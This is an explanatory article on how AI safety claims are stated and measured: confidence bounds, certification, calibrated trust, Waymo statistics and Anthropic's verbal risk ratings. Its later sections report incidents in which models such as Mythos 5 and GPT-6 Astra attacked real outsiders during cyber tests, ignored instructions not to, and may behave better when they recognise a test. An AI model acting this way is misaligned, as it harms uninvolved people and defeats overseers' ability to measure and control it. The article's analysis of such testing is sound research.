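# Probabilistic and Certified Safety Claims for AI Systems

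## What it means to call an AI system safe

A safety claim is a statement that an AI system will not cause a given harm, or is unlikely to, and it is meant for other people to rely on. Developers make these claims when they release a system, and regulators and buyers use them to decide which systems to allow or buy. The two main forms are probabilistic and certified claims. A probabilistic claim gives the likelihood of a harm, in numbers or in words. A certified claim is that the system has passed a stated pass-or-fail check, such as an audit or a mathematical proof.

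The maker of a chatbot that answers patients' questions about symptoms and medicines might advertise it as "fewer than 1 dangerous answer in 10,000", "very low risk" or "certified safe". All three descriptions could be true of the same chatbot at the same time, and a patient could do little with any of them without knowing more.

Even the number, which looks the most complete, depends on how the maker defines a dangerous answer. Advice to double a dose of a blood thinner surely counts, while failing to send someone with mild chest pain to hospital may or may not. It also depends on whether the 10,000 questions were written by engineers for a test or came from real patients, who leave things out and misspell drug names. The maker may have changed the software since the count. The amount of harm to expect also depends on how many questions the chatbot answers. If it answers 200,000 a day, a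 rate just under 1 in 10,000 still allows almost 20 dangerous answers daily.

"Very low risk" is a verbal probability, a word or phrase used in place of a number. It has the same gaps, and readers must also guess the number. The statistician David Spiegelhalter gives an example in *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (Scientific American, 2024). In 1961, American military chiefs gave a planned invasion of Cuba a 30 percent chance of success. The report that reached President Kennedy had "a fair chance" instead of the figure, and the invasion, at the Bay of Pigs, was a fiasco.

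"Certified safe" contains no likelihood at all. A reader learns that somebody checked something and that the chatbot passed.

None of the three descriptions specifies a scope, meaning the system version, uses, harms and period that a claim covers. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, illustrates the problem with a coffee pot. A buyer can't conclude that the pot is electrically safe from a standard that covers only the cord and not the heating element. Similarly, an assessor could check thoroughly and honestly that the chatbot keeps medical records private, but the result would provide no evidence about overdoses.

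### Frequency and degree of belief

"One in 10,000" can be an observed frequency, calculated by putting a large number of questions to the chatbot and dividing the number of dangerous answers by the number of questions. When the figure comes from such a test, the words "fewer than" often signal a confidence bound, a limit on the failure rate calculated from the results by a method that is right in a stated share of cases, such as 95%. The same figure can also be a degree of belief, a measure of how confident a person or group is that the harm will occur.

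Spiegelhalter uses a coin to show the difference between randomness and ignorance. He asks for the chance of heads before the flip, and most people say 50–50. He then flips the coin, looks at it, covers it and asks again. People hesitate, then give the same answer, although nothing random remains and the number now reflects only their ignorance.

Philosophers have tried to define degrees of belief precisely in terms of bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives an analysis in which your degree of belief in an event is the price at which you would as readily buy as sell a bet that pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives a 1% chance that the chatbot will contribute to a death this year would consider £1 a fair price for a bet that pays £100. These prices must be consistent with one another, or an opponent can guarantee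 that the person loses money. Suppose an assessor gives 1% to a first death from an overdose, 1% to a first death from a missed emergency, and 5% to a first death from either cause. If each bet pays £100, an opponent can sell the assessor the combined bet for £5 and buy the two separate bets from the assessor for £1 each. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the assessor loses £3.

This argument guarantees only consistency. Two experts can each be consistent while one puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in a million. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, hold that evidence supports a hypothesis to a certain degree regardless of what anyone believes. But Williamson declines to give a procedure for measuring that degree, so his view doesn't give the two experts a way to settle their disagreement.

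This matters most for harms that have never happened. Estimating a frequency requires a series of similar trials in which the harm could have occurred and been counted. Suppose the worry is that one faulty update to the chatbot will lead thousands of clinics to give the same wrong dose within a week. Nobody has a series of comparable updates to count. An assessor can measure some things, such as how often the new version misstates a dose in testing, but has to judge how many clinics would follow the advice and how soon a pharmacist would notice. The resulting figure is therefore a degree of belief, however precisely it is stated.

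A rule that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed for learning from experience, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, puts numbers on the point. Sort outcomes into k kinds. If one kind has turned up n times in N trials, the probability that the next outcome is of that kind is

(n + λ/k) / (N + λ)

where λ is a positive number that the user of the rule picks in advance. The larger λ is, the less the evidence counts. Now sort the chatbot's answers into good, useless and dangerous, so that k is 3, and suppose that 10,000 trials produced no dangerous answer. With λ set at 3, the probability that the next answer is dangerous comes to about 1 in 10,000; with λ at 30, about 1 in 1,000. With no trials at all it is 1 in 3 for every λ, a figure that reflects nothing except the decision to sort answers into three kinds. Critics of Carnap object that any choice of λ is arbitrary.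 Evidence reduces the damage that an arbitrary starting point can do, and for an unprecedented harm there is very little evidence to do it.

Degrees of belief can still be useful. Nobody can look up the true probability of rain on a particular day, but anyone can check whether it rained on about 70 percent of the days for which a forecaster gave a 70 percent chance. Measured frequencies also rest on judgement. Spiegelhalter points out that even the standard analysis of a large medical trial assumes that patients' outcomes are independent and that everyone in a group has the same underlying chance of survival, neither of which is strictly true. The chatbot's tester likewise assumes that the test questions resemble the ones patients will ask. Experience can correct that assumption fairly quickly, but a wrong guess about a once-in-a-century disaster may go uncorrected for a very long time.

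### Three meanings of "certified"

In its ordinary commercial sense, certification is written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. This definition comes from *Conformity assessment*, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The written assurance is called a conformity certificate. ISO writes standards but doesn't issue certificates, so an "ISO certificate" always comes from another body, whose competence has to be judged separately.

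Computer scientists also use the word for a mathematical proof. Formal verification is a proof that a system has a precisely stated property for every input in a stated range. A programmer might prove, for example, that the chatbot's dose calculator never recommends more than the maximum in its drug table for any patient weight from 40 to 150 kilograms. That would be far stronger than a clean test record because it covers every weight in the range, but the proof would still hold if the maximum in the table were wrong. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in a lecture posted on a University of Cambridge website, remarks that where we have guarantees or proofs we do not need to trust. That is true of the proven property, but a patient still has to trust that somebody chose the right property and copied the table correctly.

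In the remaining and loosest meaning, the maker checks its own product and announces that it conforms. This is properly called a supplier's declaration of conformity. Electropedia's *first-party attestation* (2018), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), advises against the term "self-certification" because readers may confuse it with the work of certification bodies. The International Accreditation Forum's *Self certification is not a real thing* dismisses the term as a catchphrase "with no substance", but grants that a company which openly declares its own compliance is at least being truthful. According to Carnahan and Phelps, such declarations generally suit cases in which a faulty product would do little damage, or in which the authorities can punish the supplier or get the product off the market. A chatbot that advises on drug doses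 does not obviously meet the first condition.

Under the definitions in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a check by a consultant whom the maker controls is still a first-party check, so hiring an outsider does not by itself turn a declaration into a certificate. A hospital that audits its supplier performs a second-party check, because it has an interest as a user. A third party must be independent of the provider and have no user interest. The IEC notes that a statement of conformity, even from a third party, does not in itself give the buyer any contractual or legal guarantee.

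### What a certificate can cover

The ISO/IEC vocabulary lists products, processes, services, data, designs, persons and organisations among the things assessors can certify. For AI, the distinction that causes the most trouble is between certifying a product and certifying a management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to run its work.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard of the latter kind. ISO describes it as a set of requirements for establishing, maintaining and improving an AI management system within an organisation. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had obtained certification under the standard "for our AI management system", and named the issuer, Schellman Compliance, and the body that had accredited Schellman as a competent certifier. The announcement is accurate, but the certificate covers the company's procedures, so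 it can't be used to work out how often Claude gives a dangerous answer.

Other announcements make it less clear what was certified. Salesforce, a business software company, reported "ISO 42001 accreditation for Agentforce, Einstein (AI Platform) and Slack AI". This sounds like an assessment of three products, but the company goes on to explain that the award concerns its AI practices. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that an "organisation" under the standard may be a single department, so the certified organisation can also be smaller than the name on the certificate suggests.

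The model sits between the product and the organisation. The imagined chatbot probably runs on a general-purpose language model that other firms use for different purposes, and people disagree about whether anyone can certify such a model as safe. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts two traditions. Safety engineers have usually assessed a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on certain roads, at certain speeds and in certain weather. Work on the most advanced general models looks at dangers that do not depend on one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

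Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety are meaningless without a specified context. Their main concern is misuse. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious link, and a model that writes the email has no access to the linked page, so only a model that refused to write emails could be guaranteed never to help a phisher. They allow exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since a model can be the right place for a safeguard that doesn't make it safe for every use. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think it makes sense to study models in the case of medical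 advice. Even there, a model's low error rate supports a claim about patients only if the claim specifies which patients and what they will do with the answers.

### Audiences and calibrated trust

People rely on safety claims for different decisions. A patient decides whether to act on one answer, a hospital chooses between suppliers, and a regulator decides whether to permit sales. An investor wants to know whether the company faces a costly failure, while some experts may care mostly about whether the test method was sound.

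It is hard to write one safety document that serves every audience. O'Neill observes in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that managers, boards and shareholders can use audit evidence to improve performance, while the wider public can use it to judge whom to trust. Evidence that works well for improving performance is often too technical for the public. Simplified versions such as school league tables are easier to read, but they depend on assumptions that limit how far anyone should trust them. A safety badge on a chatbot's home page has the same weakness, while a 200-page test report is too technical for the public.

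O'Neill argues that a safety claim should help people place their trust well, because trust is valuable to those who give it only if it is well placed. On this view, an audit that encourages trust in the untrustworthy is not worth having. Automation researchers reached a similar position through practical work, and ergonomics specialists have studied the right level of trust in machines since the 1980s, as *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) recounts. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) provides the standard definitions. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and calibrated trust as trust that matches the system's reliability.

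Trusting automation too much or too little can cause harm. Lee and See mention the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not step in when the automated navigation failed and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) point out in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that refusing a reliable system in medicine can itself harm people.

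Lee and See add two requirements that bear on safety claims. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. If one chatbot errs once in 1,000 answers and another once in 100,000, but both carry the same badge, a buyer who looks only at the badge will trust them equally. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions. A patient whose trust is specific might rely on a chatbot for advice about a cold but still check an infant's dose with a pharmacist.

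There is some disagreement about whether matching a system's trustworthiness is enough to make trust calibrated. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes trust in automation as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. By that stricter test, a patient who trusts a good chatbot because its logo looks official does not have calibrated trust, because they would have trusted a bad one with the same logo just as much.

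## Failure rates measured in tests and in use

A patient can judge how much to trust the medical chatbot only if somebody has measured how reliable it is. Each step from testing the chatbot to publishing a figure such as "below 0.1%" involves choices that change what the figure means.

### From test answers to a published figure

The tester first has to define a failure. One workable definition is an answer that two doctors, reading separately, both judge could put a patient who followed it in hospital. The details can matter in court, as when a medical AI company's advertised error rate led to a legal case in Texas. The failure rate also depends on the unit counted. If a chatbot fails once in 1,000 answers and a typical conversation contains ten answers, about 1 conversation in 100 contains a failure.

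Next the tester draws the cases, ideally at random from real patients' questions, puts them to the chatbot and counts the dangerous answers. Suppose that 3,000 questions produce none. The observed rate is zero, but publishing zero as the chatbot's failure rate would be reckless, since a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer once in 5,000 on average has a 55% chance of giving none in 3,000.

The tester can publish a confidence bound instead. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that one answer is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent answers are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

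(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 3,000 clean answers, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. One failure among the n trials would raise it to about 4.7/n, and two failures to about 6.3/n. At 99% confidence, the bound for a run with no failures is about 4.6/n.

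When used honestly, the method gives a correct bound at least 95% of the time. Concluding that there is a 95% chance that this chatbot's rate is below 0.1% also needs a starting degree of belief, just as Carnap's rule needs a value for λ. The practical difference is small in this case. Someone who starts out thinking every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely will be 95% confident of almost the same bound after 3,000 clean answers.

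The method fails if the tester publishes only good results. A company might have twenty versions of a chatbot, each of which fails slightly more than once in 1,000 answers. Each version has a nearly 5% chance of passing 3,000 questions without a failure, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. If the company releases that version and advertises a failure rate "below 0.1%", the claim is false even though the arithmetic is correct.

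The last step is to state the scope. A full version of the claim might read: "In March, version 2.3 gave no dangerous answers, as judged by two doctors, to 3,000 questions drawn at random from those sent by adult patients in Britain; the 95% upper bound is 0.1%." This is clumsier than "below 0.1%", but a hospital could check it. To decide whether 0.1% is low enough, somebody has to choose a risk threshold, the level of risk above which nobody may release or use the system.

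### What a small rate adds up to

At ten million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures a day. The clean test can't rule out that many, though the true number could be zero. To support a claim of no more than one failure a day at that volume, the tester would need 30 million trials without a failure. A report of the rate should therefore include the number of uses, though readers often neglect denominators even when they have them.

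For some harms one failure is already too many, and then the useful quantity is the chance of at least one. If each use independently carries a risk p, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each use of a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, 100,000 uses will produce one failure on average. Some batches of that size will contain two or three failures and others none, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. A service with ten million uses a day reaches 100,000 uses in under a quarter of an hour. After 300,000 uses, the chance of at least one failure is 95%. This is the rule of three in reverse. Once the number of uses n reaches 3/p, where p is the failure rate per use, a failure is so likely that seeing none is evidence of a lower rate.

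A failure rate that poses little risk to one patient can still produce many dangerous answers across all users. If each answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous, someone who asks the chatbot ten questions a year has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer that year. The company, at ten million answers a day, should expect about 100 dangerous answers every day.

### What breaks the number

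This arithmetic assumes that the test resembles real use. Suppose that 1 patient question in 50 concerns an infant's dose, that the chatbot gets a tenth of those dangerously wrong, and that the engineers who wrote the test didn't think to include any. Those questions alone produce a failure rate of 0.2% in use, twice the published bound, and adding more test questions about adults would not reveal it.

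It also assumes that the checkers notice every failure. If they catch only a share d of them, a clean record supports a bound of 3/(dn), so a bound of 0.1% rises to 0.2% when reviewers miss half the dangerous answers. The tester rarely knows d. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed an incident. The company scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had got into real outside systems, and reported three. The scan had missed a set of records in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluation organisation, and found a fourth incident in it, dating from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged. This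 turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious. The wider search is much better evidence than the first, although neither can count failures it does not detect.

Dependence between trials is harder to spot. Suppose the 3,000 test questions are 300 patient stories, each worded ten ways. If the chatbot always handles all ten wordings in the same way, the tester has only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1%. Usually the effective number of independent trials is somewhere between 300 and 3,000. Survey statisticians estimate it by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of related trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 questions are equivalent to about 545 independent trials, and the bound is roughly 0.55%.

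Real failures do cluster. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models and counted 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. These occurred in 10 of the runs, so 8% of runs included such an action, although dividing 19 by 122 gives 16%. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, which leaves 1 such run among the other models' 79.

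Testers' mistakes can also produce a batch of failures. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news report on the incident, says that some of the challenges prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route anyway in 7 of the 10 runs with these faulty instructions. Those seven runs have a common cause, so they are weaker evidence about its behavior in other situations than seven unrelated failures would be.

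The last and most routine problem is that test results for one model may not hold for its successor. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than its earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A customer who relied on the earlier models' results would have underestimated how often the new one attempts such attacks.

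### Forecasting outputs too rare to catch

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer 99 times and a dangerous one the next time. A single safe answer therefore doesn't show how likely a dangerous one was. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this randomness to estimate risks that a small test would miss.

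For each test query they estimate the probability p that the model produces the unwanted output, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and makes very small probabilities easier to compare. The mathematics of extreme values suggests that, among the riskiest queries, the share that score above ψ follows a simple rule:

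ln(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. With 1,000 queries, those scores show how the risk grows from the worst 1 in 100 to the worst 1 in 1,000. The extended line forecasts the risk for the worst 1 in 100,000, a query the test probably didn't include.

The forecasts were tested on 100,000 model-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to extract instructions for making the substance. Forecasts from small samples of queries were compared with results from much larger samples. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts about the single worst query, 72% fell within a factor of ten across all settings, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of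 about 50, so some of the misses were very large. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error here because they reassure the developer. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

The method was better at forecasting how often high-risk queries would appear, though its forecasts were still off by a factor of six or seven on average. That is useful for planning but imprecise. If it forecasts one such query in a million for a service with ten million uses a day, or ten a day, the actual number could easily be anywhere from about 2 to 60.

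Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad output over a whole deployment. They use the accumulation formula from above, except that each query has its own probability:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the output, because someone who keeps trying will eventually succeed by luck, without finding a reliable method.

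The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. A developer who tests thousands of queries and serves billions has to extrapolate to a deployment about a million times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold at that scale but lacked the resources to check. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source. Real attackers change their questions once they see what the model refuses, and patients begin to ask about drugs that did not exist when the test questions were collected. The method therefore accounts for the size of a deployment but does not solve the problem of unrepresentative tests.

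### Waymo's crash record

Makers of driverless cars can avoid that problem by counting failures in real use. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the longest public record. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, through January 2025, with benchmarks for human drivers. They took the crash data from reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator, and matched the benchmarks to the same cities, road types and vehicle types. Waymo's rate of intersection crashes between vehicles with a reported injury was 96% below the human rate (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). Its rate of intersection crashes in which an airbag went off was 91% lower. Waymo reported that, over 127 million miles through September 2025, its overall rate of serious-injury crashes was about 90% below the human benchmark.

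The main dispute is about the human figures. Many people never report minor crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report even small ones, so a fair comparison requires an estimate of how many human crashes are missing. The estimate matters less for severe crashes, which are harder to hide. The comparison also depends on which drivers are included. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers, so it is easier to beat than a sober driver in a new car would be. The average driver is a sensible comparison for a city that wants to know what happens when robotaxis replace its current traffic, but a careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi needs a different one.

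The figures also pool many versions of the software and come only from the places where Waymo was driving, so they are weak evidence about a city with heavy snow. A lower death rate is even harder to show. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.25 per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a trial, the rule of three requires about 240 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that a driverless car does better. Even zero deaths over 56.7 million miles would have shown only that the rate was below about 5 per 100 million. The strong evidence on injuries makes a lower death rate plausible, but that mileage was too low to show it directly.

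### Two readings of the Mythos 5 replays

A language model, unlike a car, might behave more carefully if it detects signs that someone is collecting statistics on its behaviour. The two organisations that investigated the July incident disagree about this possibility.

Both published their findings on 23 October 2026. Anthropic explains that the testers had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the safeguards against cyber misuse in the original tests, so the 21% rate does not describe the product that customers use. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

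Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe two sets of experiments with a simulated internet in the institute's full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. For one set, they restarted the original run just before the attack and edited the model's notes to add evidence that the target was a real, unrelated person. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed run, although it usually acknowledged when asked separately that the attack would harm someone. When they added a section to the notes with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

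In the other, broader set, the researchers gave eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI 100 varied scenarios, each a cybersecurity task with a permitted target. They recorded how often a model attempted a full attack on outsiders, and read the models' written reasoning to find out why they had stopped in the other cases.

| Model | Developer | Runs with a full attack attempt | Main reason in the model's reasoning for stopping |
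|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
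| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom have different meanings. GPT-5.5 stopped mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might have scored differently on an easier target. In the replays of the original incident, which began with the attack already under way, GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 often attacked. Opus 5.5 did not attack in either set, but even its statistical bound is modest, since zero attacks in 100 independent trials is compatible with a rate of up to 3%. Mythos 5.1's 0.3% requires nearly 300 runs or more, so the researchers must have repeated scenarios, but repeated runs of one scenario are not independent.

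Anthropic's models made after Mythos 5 clearly scored better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggested improved alignment training, which is meant to make a model respect its developers' intentions and limits, may have contributed. But Järviniemi and colleagues write that they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently in real use. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, and the newer Anthropic models did so far more often.

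Both explanations can be true, and neither organisation has ruled out the other's, but they support very different safety claims. The low failure rates should carry over to real use if training caused the improvement, but they describe only how the models behave in tests if the models improved because they recognised they were being tested.

Suspicion can also make a test overstate the danger, because a model that thinks the whole internet around it is fake may attack in the belief that there is no victim. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included statements that its tools were returning made-up results, so its 32% result is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that testers take such attacks seriously, because in July Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated when the target was a real person. Their position treats good and bad results differently, which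 is reasonable because an attack in a test proves that the model is capable of choosing one, while restraint by a model that suspects a test doesn't show what it would do otherwise. UK AISI had given a similar warning about an earlier result, in which Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 made no unprompted attempt to sabotage safety research.

If developers measured how often a model recognises that it is being tested, they could calculate the effect on a published failure rate. Suppose a model recognises a share s of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining trials are evidence about ordinary use, so n trials without a failure support an upper bound of 3/((1 − s)n) on the failure rate. For 3,000 such trials, the bound is 0.1% if the model recognises none of them, 0.18% if it recognises 43% (leaving 1,710 trials), and 10% if it recognises 99% (leaving 30).

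Anthropic publishes something close to *s*. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, notes that the company found signs of test awareness shaping a real choice in 43% of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, an outsider cannot tell whether the correction should be closer to 0.18% or to 10%, or whether the published rate is too high.

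## Risk stated in words by frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, state the risk of a global catastrophe as a degree of belief, mostly in words. Anthropic has published a series of such ratings since October 2025. It uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to humanity's existence.

### From "very low" to "low"

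The series began with a pilot report for Anthropic, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models taking misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. A model is misaligned when it acts against the principles its developers tried to give it, for instance by quietly falsifying research into the safety of its successor.

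| Published | Main models covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |

Anthropic first used the February wording in a report on Opus 4.6 alone. It repeated it two weeks later in its *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first of its regular reports on all its models. The April rating comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The company thought the risk had gone up by then because Mythos Preview was much more capable than earlier models and worked with less supervision. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It still called the risk "very low", so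 the phrase covers at least two levels of risk that its staff could tell apart.

Anthropic also changed the danger it was rating. In February, it rated sabotage that raises the risk of "catastrophic outcomes", including innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. In April, it excluded honest mistakes and replaced "catastrophic outcomes" with "significantly harmful outcomes". Excluding mistakes narrows the definition but counting less severe outcomes widens it, so the ratings don't reliably show whether the risk rose or fell.

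When Anthropic rated four dangers in February, it used "low" both for the step above "very low" and as a general term that included "very low". It rated sabotage and the production of known kinds of chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and automated research and development (R&D) "very low". Only novel chemical or biological weapons were rated "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Directly below these ratings, the company wrote that risks were "low" for each of the four.

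Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers the company's models as of 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company attributed the higher misalignment rating to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". It added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Anthropic had asked a copy of Mythos 5 with access to internal documents to review the draft, and published the review. The model wrote that senior people had argued both for and against raising the rating, and that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called its criticisms fair.

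The Next Web puts the increase down to uncertainty and not to new evidence, but the two are hard to separate when the rating is a degree of belief. Suppose Anthropic's assessors put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01% if their arguments are sound and at 5% if the arguments are wrong. If they see a 2% chance that the arguments are wrong, the overall risk is

0.98 × 0.01% + 0.02 × 5% ≈ 0.11%

Suppose some embarrassing incidents raise that 2% to 10%. The overall risk becomes about 0.51%, more than four times as high, although the arguments are unchanged. Greater doubt about a reassuring argument is a good reason to raise the rating.

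In the August report, Anthropic also raised its February rating for weapons from "very low" to "low", because the assessors had overlooked a way for people to reach the models. The company had discovered that from May 2025 to April 2026 its weapons filters were not running on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they had generated some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages, and staff read the suspicious conversations that were not part of deliberate safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company wrote that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely.

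### Whether the words have numbers

The August rating for misalignment rests on eight claims, all of which Anthropic states in words. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the document section by section in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He doesn't think a strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium", which in his view leaves the conclusion "kind of vibey".

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, a Risk Report must include an analysis of the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, and an overall assessment. The policy doesn't require a probability or other numbers. On the policy's web page, however, Anthropic (2026) says that Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

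A footnote in Anthropic's April report gives a rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of the "very large increase" that concerns the company. The rise is proportional, so it could mean going from 2% to 3% or from 10% to 15%, and the footnote doesn't give a starting level. It also doesn't give the likelihood that a model will cause such an increase, which is what "very low" is meant to describe.

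Anthropic's staff may have had good reasons to avoid a number. They wrote in August that they had no consensus on a specific likelihood for automated R&D, and a single figure would have hidden that disagreement. A single word hides it too. The company could have published the range of its experts' estimates, so that readers could see roughly how large the risk was and how much the experts disagreed. Experiments on verbal probabilities suggest that, without such numbers, readers will interpret the same word as very different probabilities.

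### How Anthropic built the August rating

Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that misaligned computations would cause despite its safeguards. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A computation counts as misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for Claude, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

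The company then divides up the total, treating misalignment that somebody creates on purpose, for example by planting bad training data, as a separate risk that it rates low (Claim 8). For misalignment that arises by accident, it lists eight pathways to catastrophe, including a model putting less than full effort into safety research, copying itself out of the company's control, or distorting decisions within a major government. Claim 7 is that this list is good enough. thezvi disagrees, arguing that showing eight foreseen dangers are under control is weak evidence about an unforeseen one.

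Anthropic sorts the accidental cases by whether it already has reason to think the misalignment exists. It divides the unknown cases further into pervasive misalignment, which occurs across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment, which needs conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. The risk from each type is a product of three factors:

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm not prevented

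The claims supply most of the factors, though not always one at a time.

| Type of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Expected harm | Prevention of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, as Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No separate rating | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Included in expected harm | Low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

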